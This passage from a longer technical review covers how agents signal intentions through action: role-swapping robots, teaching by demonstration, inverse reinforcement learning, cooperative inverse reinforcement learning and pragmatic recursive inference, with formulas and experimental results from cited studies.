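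The planner also needs to know more than a legible robot does. In the study, the robot knew the human's task and that the human was unsure of the destination. It could therefore work out the value of a signal, just as the leader in the two-robot example could because it knew the penalty for a wrong guess.

Li describes a method that Bernardini and colleagues proposed in 2024, which also avoids signalling earlier than necessary. The designer sets the maximum number of observations an observer may need to identify an agent's destination. The method then converts the map into a network, merging routes that would look identical to the observer, and checks whether the network has a separate path for each destination. If it does, a standard algorithm finds the set of such paths with the lowest total cost. This limit replaces a legibility weight, but the designer still has to know how soon the observer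 needs the information.

### Taking turns to signal

In all of these tasks, one agent has information that the others need. In other tasks, each agent often knows something that the other doesn't. *Learning from My Partner's Actions* (Losey, Li and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of two robots carrying a table across a room, each of which can see only some of the obstacles. If one robot suddenly pulls to the left, it may have seen an obstacle, but it may also be reacting to its partner's last push or trying to find out what the partner knows. To interpret the pull, the partner needs a model of the first robot, which has to include the first robot's model of the partner, and so on without end.

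Losey and colleagues break this circle by giving the robots roles. The speaker acts only on what it can see. The listener assumes that the speaker does so, infers what the speaker must have seen, and combines this with its own observations. The listener is a literal observer, and the roles ensure that its assumption about the speaker is true. The speaker doesn't have to exaggerate its movements, because the listener already knows that they are based only on what the speaker can see.

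A robot that is always the speaker never learns what its partner sees, so the robots have to swap roles. Losey and colleagues give an example of a system that two robots could control together if they shared their observations, but that becomes unstable when the roles are fixed, whatever control settings the designer picks.

They also prove that a team that swaps roles can match one that shares all its observations, provided each robot's action fully reveals what it sees and the swaps are fast enough. The proof relies on each robot correcting, as a listener, for what it did as a speaker. Suppose a robot should apply 3 units of force given what both robots know, but would apply only 1 based on its own observations. It applies 1 unit while speaking and 5 while listening, averaging 3.

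Speakers should also act less randomly than they would in a fully informed team. The best policy for such a team might include some random variation, such as passing an obstacle on the right 30% of the time, but if the speaker copies this variation, the listener finds it harder to tell what the speaker has seen. In Losey and colleagues' model, if both robots respond equally strongly to what the speaker sees and have the same amount of random variation in the ideal policy, the speaker should halve the variance of its actions. The listener has no reason to reduce its variance, because nobody is learning from its actions at that moment.

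The researchers tested the roles in a simulated version of the table task, with 1,000 random layouts for each condition. Every obstacle had the same known size, so a single action could convey the position of the nearest one. The results table shows the share of layouts in which the team reached its goal without a collision. Teams whose robots shared everything they saw always succeeded.

| Obstacles | Swap every step | Swap every 4 steps | Swap every 16 steps | Fixed speaker and listener | Two speakers |
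|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.914 | 0.827 | 0.872 | 0.757 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.786 | 0.656 | 0.735 | 0.545 |
| 8 | 0.924 | 0.586 | 0.434 | 0.539 | 0.305 |

Two speakers, who each ignore what the other's actions reveal, did worst. With eight obstacles, making one robot a listener raised the success rate from 0.305 to 0.539, and swapping roles at every step raised it to 0.924. But swapping every 16 steps was worse than not swapping, probably because a robot can hit an obstacle while it waits for its turn to speak or listen.

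Teams that swapped roles did almost as well as teams that messaged each other about the nearest obstacle just as often. This was still true when obstacles varied in size, so that a single action could no longer convey everything about them. The gap was somewhat wider when the researchers added noise to both the messages and the robots' view of each other's actions. With four obstacles, teams that messaged each other continuously succeeded in 83% of layouts, and teams that swapped roles at every step succeeded in 75%.

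Losey and colleagues then had two robot arms place a rod on a table. Each arm could see only one of two obstacles, and the arms began with opposite plans for moving the rod. When both arms were speakers, or when one was always the speaker and the other always the listener, they hit an obstacle. When they swapped roles every half second, each arm worked out why the other was resisting, and they placed the rod successfully.

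The method requires that the two robots can together observe everything relevant to the task, and Losey and colleagues leave tasks with information hidden from both to future work. The robots also have to know whose turn it is to communicate. The order of turns is a convention, so a robot can't rely on it with a partner that hasn't agreed to it.

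## Teaching by demonstration: showing a task rather than doing it

A follower that infers the leader's target can finish the current trip, but the target may be different next time. A learner watching a demonstration needs to acquire something it can use again, in places the teacher never visited. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of cooking a chicken. A cook making dinner works as efficiently as possible while keeping the raw meat away from other food. When teaching a beginner, the cook might also make a point of washing their hands thoroughly in full view, because the beginner has to learn that raw meat is a hazard in any recipe.

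Showing a task differs from doing it only because the learner will apply the lesson to other tasks or places. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Communication in Action* that if the learner only had to repeat the same task in the same place, the teacher could do it well and let the learner copy every action.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a good policy. The IRL learner knows the states, the actions and their effects, but not the reward. Once it has estimated the reward, it can work out a policy of its own. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) describes these two steps as the basis of IRL methods in general.

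Inferring one goal from a short list, as the follower does, is a simple case of IRL. More often, the reward depends on features of a state, such as the colour of a floor tile, and the learner estimates a weight for each feature. If it learns in one room that orange tiles are dangerous, it can avoid them in other rooms. Maximum-likelihood IRL, a common method, adjusts the weights to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible under a Boltzmann policy.

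Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods usually assume that the demonstrator is only doing the task. But efficient behaviour can leave an observer with a lot still to learn. If a robot walks straight to the exit over white tiles, an observer can infer that the exit is its goal, but not whether orange tiles are safe, because the robot had no reason to step on one.

### Doing, observing and showing

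The model in *Showing versus Doing* has three lines. In them, j is a whole demonstration, R is a reward function, and the product runs over the steps of the demonstration:

P_doing(j | R) = Π exp(β Q_R(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q_R(s, a′))

P_observing(R | j) ∝ P_doing(j | R) P(R)

P_showing(j | R) ∝ P_observing(R | j)^k

The first two lines are the Boltzmann policy and Bayes' rule, with reward functions in place of goals, and together describe a literal observer. The third line describes a teacher who predicts what this observer will conclude and favours demonstrations that lead to a strong belief in the true reward. The power k (α in the paper) sets how strong this preference is. At k = 0 the teacher picks a demonstration at random, and at a very high k it always picks the most convincing one.

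The third line comes from earlier models of how people teach concepts through examples. Suppose a teacher wants to convey "even numbers" and can show either {2, 2, 2} or {2, 18, 202}. Random draws from the even numbers, with repeats allowed, are equally likely to produce either set. But a learner who sees {2, 2, 2} will probably think the concept is "the number 2", because three 2s in a row are 125 million times as likely under that concept as under "even numbers up to 1,000", which has 500 members. The set {2, 18, 202} rules out "the number 2".

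Applied to the leader's first move when the target is A and β = 1, the model gives these probabilities:

| First move | Doing | Observer's belief in A | Showing, k = 1 | Showing, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Veer left | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| Veer right | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

A leader that is doing the task usually goes straight, and one that is showing it usually veers left. The showing formula has no term for the extra step. Effort matters only through the observer's model of what someone doing the task would do, so the teacher would rate a very wide sweep to the left even higher. The list of candidate demonstrations limits how wide the sweep can be. Ho and colleagues include only demonstrations below a maximum length that someone doing the task would produce with at least a minimum probability under one of the candidate rewards.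 These limits serve much the same purpose as the trust region in legible motion.

The model also differs from legible motion in when the observer's beliefs count. A legibility score rewards the robot for making its goal clear early, while the showing formula depends only on what the observer believes at the end, so a teacher can save the most informative step for last.

### How people change their behaviour when they teach

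Ho and colleagues tested the model in two online experiments with 60 people each, excluding one person from the first and two from the second for missing data. In the first experiment, participants moved around a grid with three possible goals and knew which one was correct. The Do group earned a bonus for reaching it. The Show group earned a bonus based on how well a partner did afterwards. The partner would see their moves but would not know the goal.

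To reach one of the goals, a person could go up and then right, or right and then up. Both routes take the same number of steps, but going right first involves more moves that would also suit another goal. For this goal and a second one with a similar choice, the researchers counted how often people entered from the side that made the goal clearer. People in the Show group did so an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 in the Do group.

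People made this effort even though reaching the goal would have revealed it anyway. But the clearer route in the example was no longer than the other, so the result shows only that people prefer the clearer of two equally good routes. For the third goal, the model predicted no difference between the groups, yet people in the Show group zigzagged more often. They may have done so to signal that they were heading directly for the goal, since a zigzag is the closest thing to a diagonal on a grid.

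The second experiment used a grid with a yellow goal, white tiles that were always safe, and orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each of these three colours could be safe or could take away 2 points, which made eight possible reward functions. All participants knew which colours were safe. Those in the Show group also knew that a partner would watch them, without seeing their points, and then play on a different grid where the same colours were safe.

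The Do group took efficient routes. The Show group made detours across several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and went back and forth where two safe colours met. The Show group revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 in the Do group. Both groups won about the same number of points, because extra steps were not penalised.

Careless play alone does not explain these detours. The researchers also fitted a model of someone who is only doing the task, with as much randomness as best fit the data, but it described the Show group less well than the teaching model did.

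The demonstrations also helped maximum-likelihood IRL, an algorithm that does not account for teaching. It recovered weights closer to the true ones from the Show group's paths than from the Do group's. This makes sense, because the algorithm interprets behaviour literally and the model's teacher picks demonstrations for an observer that does the same. Milli and Dragan later reanalysed the data to see how much a learner loses by making the wrong assumption about its teacher.

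### Why the model predicts loops

A demonstrator goes back and forth over a tile because a literal observer counts each step as new evidence. Suppose a step onto an orange tile is twice as likely if orange is safe as if it is dangerous, and the step back onto white is equally likely either way. Each round trip then doubles the odds that orange is safe. An observer who starts with a probability of 0.50 reaches 0.67 after one trip, 0.80 after two, 0.89 after three and 0.94 after four.

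A loop works whenever the teacher can repeat a revealing step without taking a misleading one on the way back. Lepers and colleagues' agent used the same effect when it kept returning to the one visible row of its maze. The model predicts loops only when extra steps carry a small penalty. If the penalty were large, someone doing the task would almost never walk in circles, and the limits on candidate demonstrations would rule out the longer loops.

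The arithmetic also assumes that the observer treats every pass as new evidence, which real observers may not do. A learner might begin to doubt that a teacher who keeps circling has any clear intention, as some of the people who watched Fukuchi and colleagues' agent did.

### Planning for the world and for a mind

*Communication in Action* models a demonstration as planned step by step rather than chosen as a whole. It distinguishes instrumental planning, which aims to change the world (getting a child's shoes tied), from belief-directed planning, which aims to change someone's mind (getting the child to understand how to tie them). A parent who ties the shoes slowly, with exaggerated movements, is doing both at once.

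The teacher's action values therefore depend on the state s and on the literal observer's belief b:

Q(s, b, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r + w (b′(true) − b(true)) + γ max Q(s′, b′, a′)]

Here b(true) is the probability the observer assigns to the truth, r is the task reward and w is the legibility weight, which the paper calls β. In the earlier planning terms, this is an OAMDP with a belief reward for each improvement in the observer's belief.

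The step-by-step version penalizes the teacher's effort. In the orange tile example, with w = 10, no discounting and a penalty of 1 point for each round trip, the first trip raises the belief by 0.17, which is worth 1.7 points. The second is worth 1.3 points, and the third would be worth only 0.9, which is less than the penalty, so the teacher stops after two trips. In the original model, only the limit on length stops the teacher. The step-by-step version can also handle actions with uncertain outcomes.

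The paper's first experiment has the same task and numbers of participants as the coloured-tile experiment of 2016 and appears to be a new analysis of the same data, so it can't count as independent confirmation. In this analysis, a model of pure instrumental planning was adequate for the Do group but not for the Show group.

A second experiment, with 80 people, was about how the world works rather than what is desirable in it. People crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point per step and 10 points for landing on a red tile. Leaving a green "jumper" tile could carry them over the next tile, which happened three times out of four with strong jumper tiles and once in four with weak ones. People in the Show group also won or lost 50 points depending on whether a partner could tell from their moves which kind of jumper they had.

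A demonstrator can show that the jumpers are strong by jumping many times and letting the partner count the successes, or by trying to jump over a red tile. On average, trying to jump over a red tile loses 2.5 points to red tiles if the jumpers are strong and 7.5 if they are weak, so trying is evidence that they are strong, even if the jump fails. The risky attempt is a useful signal only if the partner thinks about the demonstrator's intentions. In simulations, a teacher who expected the partner only to count outcomes jumped more often than someone doing the task, but didn't take more risks.

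People in the Show group jumped about 0.7 times more per round than people in the Do group, and a larger share of their jumps were risky. Ho and colleagues take this as strong evidence that people plan for an observer who reasons about intentions. The models separated the two groups less clearly this time, because belief-directed planning fitted both groups better than instrumental planning did, though by a much smaller margin in the Do group.

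### How much it helps to know that someone is teaching

Ho and colleagues then showed the recorded demonstrations to new participants, telling only some of them beforehand that the demonstrator was trying to inform them. With the coloured tiles, watching a Show demonstration instead of a Do demonstration multiplied the odds of judging a colour correctly by about 1.5, while knowing the demonstrator's intention multiplied them by only 1.14. With the jumper tiles, which had 320 participants, Show demonstrations more than doubled the odds of a correct answer, and knowing the intention made no difference.

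In both cases, most of the benefit came from what the teacher did. The researchers suggest that the observer could add little in the jumper task because there were only two possible answers.

Children's reactions can depend on whether an adult is addressing them. Ho and colleagues applied their model to a 2013 study by Király, Csibra and Gergely, in which infants watched an adult switch on a light by touching it with her head. Her hands were either free or holding a blanket around her. If she had first got the infants' attention, they copied the head movement more often when her hands had been free. Otherwise, whether her hands were free made no detectable difference.

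In the model, a literal observer who sees an adult with free hands switch on a light with her head will mostly put it down to a mistake, because that is an unlikely way to work a light. A pragmatic observer infers that the adult chose this odd movement for the infant to see, so using the head probably matters. When her hands are full, the blanket already explains why she used her head, so the pragmatic observer learns mainly that the light is worth switching on.

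A 2012 study by Butler and Markman fits the same account. An experimenter who was tidying up put a wooden block on some paperclips, and they stuck to it. Four-year-olds later spent longer testing similar blocks for magnetism if the experimenter had said "Look, watch this". Without those words, it made no difference whether he placed the block deliberately or seemed to drop it. Putting the block on the paperclips wasn't part of tidying up, so a literal observer treats it as noise, while a pragmatic observer can see it as a way of making a point.

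This suggests an explanation for overimitation, children's habit of copying steps that don't contribute to the result. If a child assumes that the adult is teaching, a step with no obvious use looks like something the adult wanted the child to learn. Ho and colleagues propose this explanation but don't model it. For the studies they do model, they show that the theory can reproduce known patterns over a range of settings, which is weaker support than predicting a new result.

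Addressing a child does not teach them anything if the demonstration has no visible effect. In a 2015 study by Hernik and Csibra, infants seemed to learn that a new tool peeled bananas if the demonstrator addressed them and the banana changed. When the demonstrator addressed them but the banana stayed the same, the researchers found no sign of learning. In the model, a pragmatic observer amplifies the conclusion that a literal observer would draw, and a literal observer would draw no conclusion from an unchanged banana.

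### Communicative intention

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1957 that to mean something by an act, a person must intend to produce a belief in an audience and also want the audience to recognise that intention. The recognition must help to produce the belief. In one of his examples, a man leaves someone else's handkerchief at a murder scene so that the detective will suspect the handkerchief's owner. The plan works only if the detective does not recognise the man's intention.

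Ho and colleagues build on this tradition. The teacher in their model meets part of Grice's condition because it chooses its actions to produce a particular belief. But it plans for a literal observer, who takes the demonstration for ordinary behaviour. The demonstration is honest, unlike the handkerchief, but both would work even if the observer never noticed the intention behind them. A pragmatic observer does notice the intention and may learn more as a result, though the teacher does not plan for this.

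To meet the whole condition, the teacher would have to plan for a pragmatic observer. It might also have to signal that it is about to communicate, as the experimenter did by saying "Look, watch this". Ho and colleagues say their framework could be extended to such cases by adding further levels at which the teacher and observer reason about each other, but they leave the teacher at the first level.

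### Artificial teachers and learners

In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) had one simulated robot arm teach another to arrange three blocks. Suppose the red and green blocks are close together, the blue one is further away, and the goal is to have blue next to green. If the teacher moves the blue block, it ends up close to both others, and the learner can't tell which one mattered. If the teacher instead moves the green block to the blue one, the goal is clear.

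The teacher learned to avoid such ambiguity through an extra reward during training. Whenever it reached a goal, it used Bayes' rule and its own policy to infer the goal from the actions it had just taken, and it received the reward if it inferred correctly. In 500 situations where a single arrangement could satisfy two goals, this teacher gave ambiguous demonstrations 9% of the time, compared with 64% for a teacher without the extra reward.

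The learner inferred the goal of each demonstration in the same way, using its own policy, and the teacher told it whether it was right. It added correctly interpreted demonstrations to its training data and practised by reinforcement learning. Some learners also received the extra reward for recognising their own goals. This reward makes their behaviour for different goals easier to tell apart, which improves the policy they use to interpret the teacher. The paper calls these learners pragmatic, but they are not pragmatic observers in the sense used here, because they don't consider why the teacher chose a demonstration.

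The table shows how often learners inferred the teacher's goal correctly and how often they could reach a goal themselves. There were 35 goals, and the figures are averages over five training runs.

| Who had the extra reward | Goal inferred, 100 demonstrations per goal | Goal reached, 100 per goal | Goal inferred, 1,000 per goal | Goal reached, 1,000 per goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 31% | 50% | 75% | 93% |
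| Teacher only | 50% | 63% | 80% | 95% |
| Learner only | 61% | 85% | 76% | 97% |
| Both | 69% | 89% | 85% | 97% |

With 100 demonstrations per goal, changing the teacher and changing the learner both helped, but changing the learner helped more. With 1,000, almost every learner could reach its goals, and the clearer teacher mattered more for inferring them. With fewer than 100, no combination mastered every goal. Even 100 per goal means 3,500 demonstrations in all, far more than a person would give.

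When the researchers also trained a learner to imitate the demonstrated actions directly, it inferred the right goal only 2.3% of the time, about as often as random guessing among 35 goals would. They explain that imitation changed the action probabilities the learner used to infer the goal.

The teacher and learner robots had the same body, actions and list of goals, so each one's policy was a reasonable guide to the other's. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues note that neither robot had a specific model of the other. A teacher that tests its demonstrations against its own policy could therefore misjudge how clear they are to a learner that sees the task differently.

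### Legible policies as lessons

A policy designed to be legible may also be good for teaching. *Guess what I'm doing* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2022) tested this with the policy legible MDP. An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) learner watched examples from either a legible or an optimal policy in 10 × 10 mazes with six possible goals. After each example, it had to infer the teacher's goal.

The legible policy had no significant advantage when the examples were successive steps of one journey, since the journey led towards the answer. When the examples were single actions from unconnected places in the maze, the learner was right about 80% of the time after five legible examples, but needed seven from the optimal policy to do as well. After about 12 examples, the two policies gave similar results.

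The advantage appeared in the second test, as one would expect, since the legible reward scores each action separately and each example in that test had to be informative by itself. But the learner only had to pick one of six known goals in the same maze, so the experiment doesn't show whether legible demonstrations would help it learn a reward for use somewhere new, as the coloured-tile experiment did.

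### Choosing what to demonstrate

A teacher can also make its lessons informative without taking detours, by choosing what to demonstrate. A driving instructor whose student can't reverse into a parking space can spend the next lesson on parking, without exaggerating the movements. In an algorithm by Kamalaruban and colleagues, the teacher always follows its best policy. It chooses only the starting point and, where chance allows several outcomes, which one to show.

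The teacher designed by Kamalaruban and colleagues looks at the current policy of an inverse reinforcement learning learner before choosing each demonstration, whereas earlier methods chose the whole set in advance. In the simpler version, the teacher knows exactly how the learner updates its reward weights, and picks the demonstration that will bring them closest to the target. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations needed in this version grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required, so halving the remaining error always takes roughly the same number of extra demonstrations. The proof assumes that the teacher can always find a demonstration that pushes the weights in nearly the right direction.

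A real teacher rarely knows how its learner updates, so a second version works with only a noisy estimate of the learner's policy. The researchers report that, in a simulated driving task, it did almost as well as the first version, and both were much faster than a teacher that picked demonstrations at random. Both versions still need some way to check what the learner can already do, whereas a teacher in the model of Ho and colleagues has to predict this from its observer model alone.

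## Observers who know they are being addressed

The teacher in Ho and colleagues' model plans for a literal observer. A pragmatic observer knows that the agent is trying to inform, so it can also learn from the actions the agent didn't take. If the agent could have signalled a goal more clearly but didn't, it probably has a different goal.

### One more step of inference

The calculation alternates between a sender, who picks an action a for a goal g, and an observer, who infers the goal from the action:

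Literal sender: P₀(a | g) ∝ exp(β Q_g(a))

Literal observer: O₀(g | a) ∝ P₀(a | g) P(g)

Informative sender: P₁(a | g) ∝ O₀(g | a)^k

Pragmatic observer: O₁(g | a) ∝ P₁(a | g) P(g)

The first three lines are the model of doing, observing and showing, applied to a single action. The fourth is Bayes' rule again, but the observer now assumes that the action came from an informative sender. The exponent k sets how strongly this sender prefers clear actions. With β = 1 and k = 2, the two-robot example gives these figures:

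| Leader's first move | Literal follower's belief in A | Informative leader's probability, target A | Informative leader's probability, target B | Pragmatic follower's belief in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Veer left | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Veer right | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.02 |

A pragmatic follower treats the left veer as a deliberate signal, about 55 times as likely for A as for B, so its belief in A rises to 0.98, compared with 0.88 for a literal follower. If followers guess in proportion to their beliefs, the detour is worthwhile when the penalty for a wrong guess exceeds about 2.1 steps with a pragmatic follower, or 2.6 with a literal one.

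Going straight still reveals nothing about the target, because the leader could have signalled either one more clearly by veering. But suppose a wall on the right blocks the right veer. A leader bound for B then has no clearer move than going straight, whereas a leader bound for A could have veered left. After a straight move, a literal follower assigns A a probability of 0.43 and a pragmatic follower assigns it 0.18, so the leader has signalled B to the pragmatic follower without taking any extra steps.

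### The source in models of language

This recursion comes from research on how people understand words in context. *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) models a listener who hears one word and has to work out which of several objects the speaker means. Suppose the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker says "blue". The word fits both blue objects, but a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits only one object. The listener therefore concludes that the speaker more likely means the blue square.

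In the model, speakers choose among the true words with probability proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of objects the word fits. This is the informative sender with k = 1, because a literal listener who heard the word would assign probability 1/n to the right object. A speaker who means the blue circle says "blue" with probability 1/3, and one who means the blue square says it with probability 1/2. If neither object stands out, a listener who hears "blue" therefore assigns probability 0.6 to the square.

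To test the model, Frank and Goodman asked 206 people to bet on which word a speaker would use and 263 others to bet on which object a speaker meant. Another group bet on the object after hearing that the speaker had used an unknown word, which measured how much each object stood out by itself. The model's predictions correlated with the average bets at 0.98 for speakers and 0.99 for listeners. Some of the listeners' cases were easy, and the correlation fell to 0.87 when cases with predictions of 0 or 100% were excluded. How much an object stood out had a correlation of only 0.19 on its own.

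Later work extended the model into the Rational Speech Act framework, which usually starts with a listener who knows what each word literally means. Actions have no dictionary meanings, so the recursion for actions starts with a sender who is only doing its task. According to *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (2022), the framework has mostly dealt with single turns and a known, fixed set of things a speaker could say. The restriction to a known set applies to actions too, because an observer can only ask why the agent didn't do something clearer if it knows what else the agent could have done.

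### A reward that only the human knows

The sender can also be a person and the observer a robot designed to help. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this situation as a two-player game. The human and the robot each have their own actions, and both receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows, such as which meal the human wants. The robot starts with a prior over θ. At each step, both players see the state of the world, act, and see what the other did.

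In a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game, the robot tries to maximise the human's reward without knowing at first what that reward is. This differs from copying the human's reward. A robot that watches someone make coffee should learn that the person wants coffee, without starting to want coffee itself. The game has no separate reward for teaching or learning, but the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, because a better-informed robot gets more reward for both of them. The two-robot example is a game of this kind, with the leader in the human's role.

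A CIRL game is a Dec-POMDP, but it is easier than most because θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an imaginary coordinator can solve it as a POMDP with a single decision-maker. The coordinator sees only what both players see, and it gives the human a rule that assigns an action to each possible θ. There is always a best pair of policies that depends only on the state and the robot's belief about θ. However, the human and the robot have to agree on such a pair before the human learns θ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow it.

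### Why an expert demonstration isn't the best reply

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the robot assumes it is watching an expert who ignores it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show with a small example that a human facing such a robot can do better by not acting like that expert. In their example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot at first considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

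An expert makes two of whichever item is worth more, and one of each only if their values are equal. If a robot that expects this sees two staples, it makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each. If a paperclip is worth 0.49 and a staple 0.51, making two staples earns 1.02, and the robot's 90 staples add 45.9. Making one of each earns 1, but the robot then adds 50. The human gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1 from the robot's output. Making one of each is the better choice whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

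The robot can make the best choice without noticing that the human is teaching. It concludes, slightly wrongly, that the two items are worth exactly the same, but making 50 of each is still its best option.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested this idea in a simulated grid where some areas were worth more than others. In the first half of each game, a simulated human steered the robot. In the second half, the robot started from a random place and collected reward by itself, using a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning. An expert human went straight to the most valuable area and stayed there, so the robot learned where that area was but little else. An instructive human chose a path that balanced earning reward against showing the robot which features to look for. In one example, this path visited both valuable areas.

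The researchers compared the two kinds of human on 500 random reward functions. After instructive demonstrations, the robot lost significantly less reward through its mistakes and estimated the reward more accurately. It learned best when it expected the human to be somewhat noisy. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, while one that expects perfect behaviour can't distinguish between reward functions that share the same best path.

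The robot in this experiment is still a literal observer, so the result shows the value of teaching without testing whether it helps the robot to know that someone is teaching.

### Robots that expect teaching

Value alignment means making sure that a machine pursues its user's actual objectives. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017), a human and a robot each take the other's reasoning into account. The human follows a Boltzmann policy, so she may make mistakes, but the value of each action includes its effect on the robot's belief and on what the robot does next. The robot interprets her actions by assuming that she follows this policy.

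The value of a human's action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the robot's interpretation depends on the action's value. To handle this circularity, Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the end of the task. At each step, they look for a human policy and a robot interpretation that fit each other, so that further rounds of reasoning would change neither. The human aims to complete the task, so she teaches the robot only as far as that helps.

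In one cooking example, the human wants soup but the robot thinks she wants salad. Both meals need bread and tomatoes, but only salad needs spinach. On her second turn, the human waits. If the robot assumes she is acting as if it already knew the recipe, it fails to correct its mistake. A pragmatic robot reasons that she would have added spinach if she had wanted salad, and helps make soup. The human does the same thing in both cases, so the different outcomes come entirely from how the robot interprets her actions.

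Fisac and colleagues also calculated how often the team would make the right meal with four possible recipes:

| Human's rationality | Human ignores the robot's uncertainty, robot is literal | Human teaches, robot is pragmatic |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| β = 2.5 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| β = 5 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Always picks the best action | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Teaching hardly helps when the human is very noisy, because the robot has trouble telling her informative actions from her mistakes. The figures are also best-case, since the simulated human behaves exactly as the robot expects.

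There may be more than one solution. Fisac and colleagues describe a person who presses a blue or a red button to ask a robot for a blue or a red object. Pressing blue to ask for the blue object works, but so does pressing blue to ask for the red one, if both the person and the robot expect it. They can't choose between these conventions just by reasoning about each other, although people tend to settle on the more obvious one.

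### Solving larger games

The coordinator's POMDP quickly becomes too large, because the coordinator has to consider every rule the human might follow. With three possible actions and six recipes, there are 3⁶ = 729 rules for turning a recipe into an action. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by using the fact that the human knows θ. For any plan the robot might follow, the planner can calculate the human's best action for each recipe directly and ignore the other rules. The result is still optimal, and the method also works for humans who make mistakes, if the planner can predict their choices from the action values.

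With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard exact method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. With four or more recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved the six-recipe game in 0.31 seconds. Adding ingredients slowed the new method more than adding recipes did. With three ingredients, it took five seconds, and the standard method did not finish within two hours.

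In the larger games, the human sometimes sent a signal by doing nothing. Suppose she wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and the robot starts by preparing meat, which both recipes need. If she wants soup, she prepares tomatoes. If she wants a sandwich, she waits, because preparing bread or more meat might confuse the robot. The robot can then infer that she wants a sandwich, because she would have prepared tomatoes if she had wanted soup.

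Malik and colleagues also tested how much of the gain depended on each player. They paired four simulated humans with four robots in a game with three ingredients and four recipes. In the table, a "teacher" considers what the robot will infer and an "expert" doesn't. A "perfect" human always picks the best action, while a "noisy" one follows a Boltzmann policy.

| Actual human | Robot expects a perfect teacher | Robot expects a noisy teacher | Robot expects a perfect expert | Robot expects a noisy expert |
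|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect teacher | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Noisy teacher | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Perfect expert | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Noisy expert | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

The human's behaviour mattered most. When she taught, a robot that modelled her as a perfect expert did as well as one that modelled her as a teacher. Only the robot that modelled her as a noisy expert did clearly worse, perhaps because it treated some of her signals as noise. This agrees with Ho and colleagues' results for human teachers and learners.

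In a pilot study, 12 people cooked with two virtual robots, one trained on the CIRL game and one that assumed the person was an expert. The difference in success across all tasks was not significant (p = 0.08), but the CIRL robot did significantly better on tasks with five recipes, the most in the study. Ten of the 12 preferred it, though the researchers had told them which robot expected teaching, which may have influenced their ratings. Many participants said they had behaved the same way with both robots. One said she always chose ingredients that would rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. If this is typical, people do some teaching even when they believe the robot doesn't expect it.

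### How deep should the recursion go?

A sender could also plan for the pragmatic observer, another observer could interpret that sender, and so on. The exponent k determines what happens to the follower's belief in A after a left veer:

| Exponent k | Literal follower | Pragmatic follower | One level deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.9997 |

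The leader makes the same move each time, so the changes come entirely from what each robot assumes about the other. With k = 2, two extra levels make the follower almost certain after one slightly wasteful step. With k = 0.5, the follower expects a leader that puts little weight on clarity, and each level weakens the signal.

Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2018), in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*, study what happens if the recursion never stops, using k = 1. Their method starts with a table of how well each signal fits each meaning. It rescales each row to add up to 1, which gives the observer's beliefs. It then does the same to each column, which gives the sender's choices, and repeats both steps. Suppose a leader can wait, which fits both A and B, or step right, which fits only B. A literal follower who sees the leader wait gives A a probability of 0.50. Over the next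 three levels the probability rises to 0.75, 0.83 and 0.88, and at the tenth level it is 0.95. In the limit, waiting means A, stepping right means B, and the follower always understands the leader.

Wang and colleagues prove that this process settles for any finite table in which every signal fits at least one meaning and every meaning has at least one signal. They also show that small changes to the starting table affect the result only slightly, so two agents whose assumptions differ a little can still understand each other. But a sender and an observer gain the full benefit only if both reason this far.

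Franke and Degen (2016), in *Reasoning in Reference Games*, tested listeners with games at two levels of difficulty. In the simple game, a listener receives the message "red hat" and sees a robot and a green monster, both wearing red hats. The available messages describe only monsters and hats, so a speaker who meant the robot could say only "red hat", while one who meant the monster could also have said "green monster". Even a listener who thinks that speakers pick any true message at random should therefore favour the robot.

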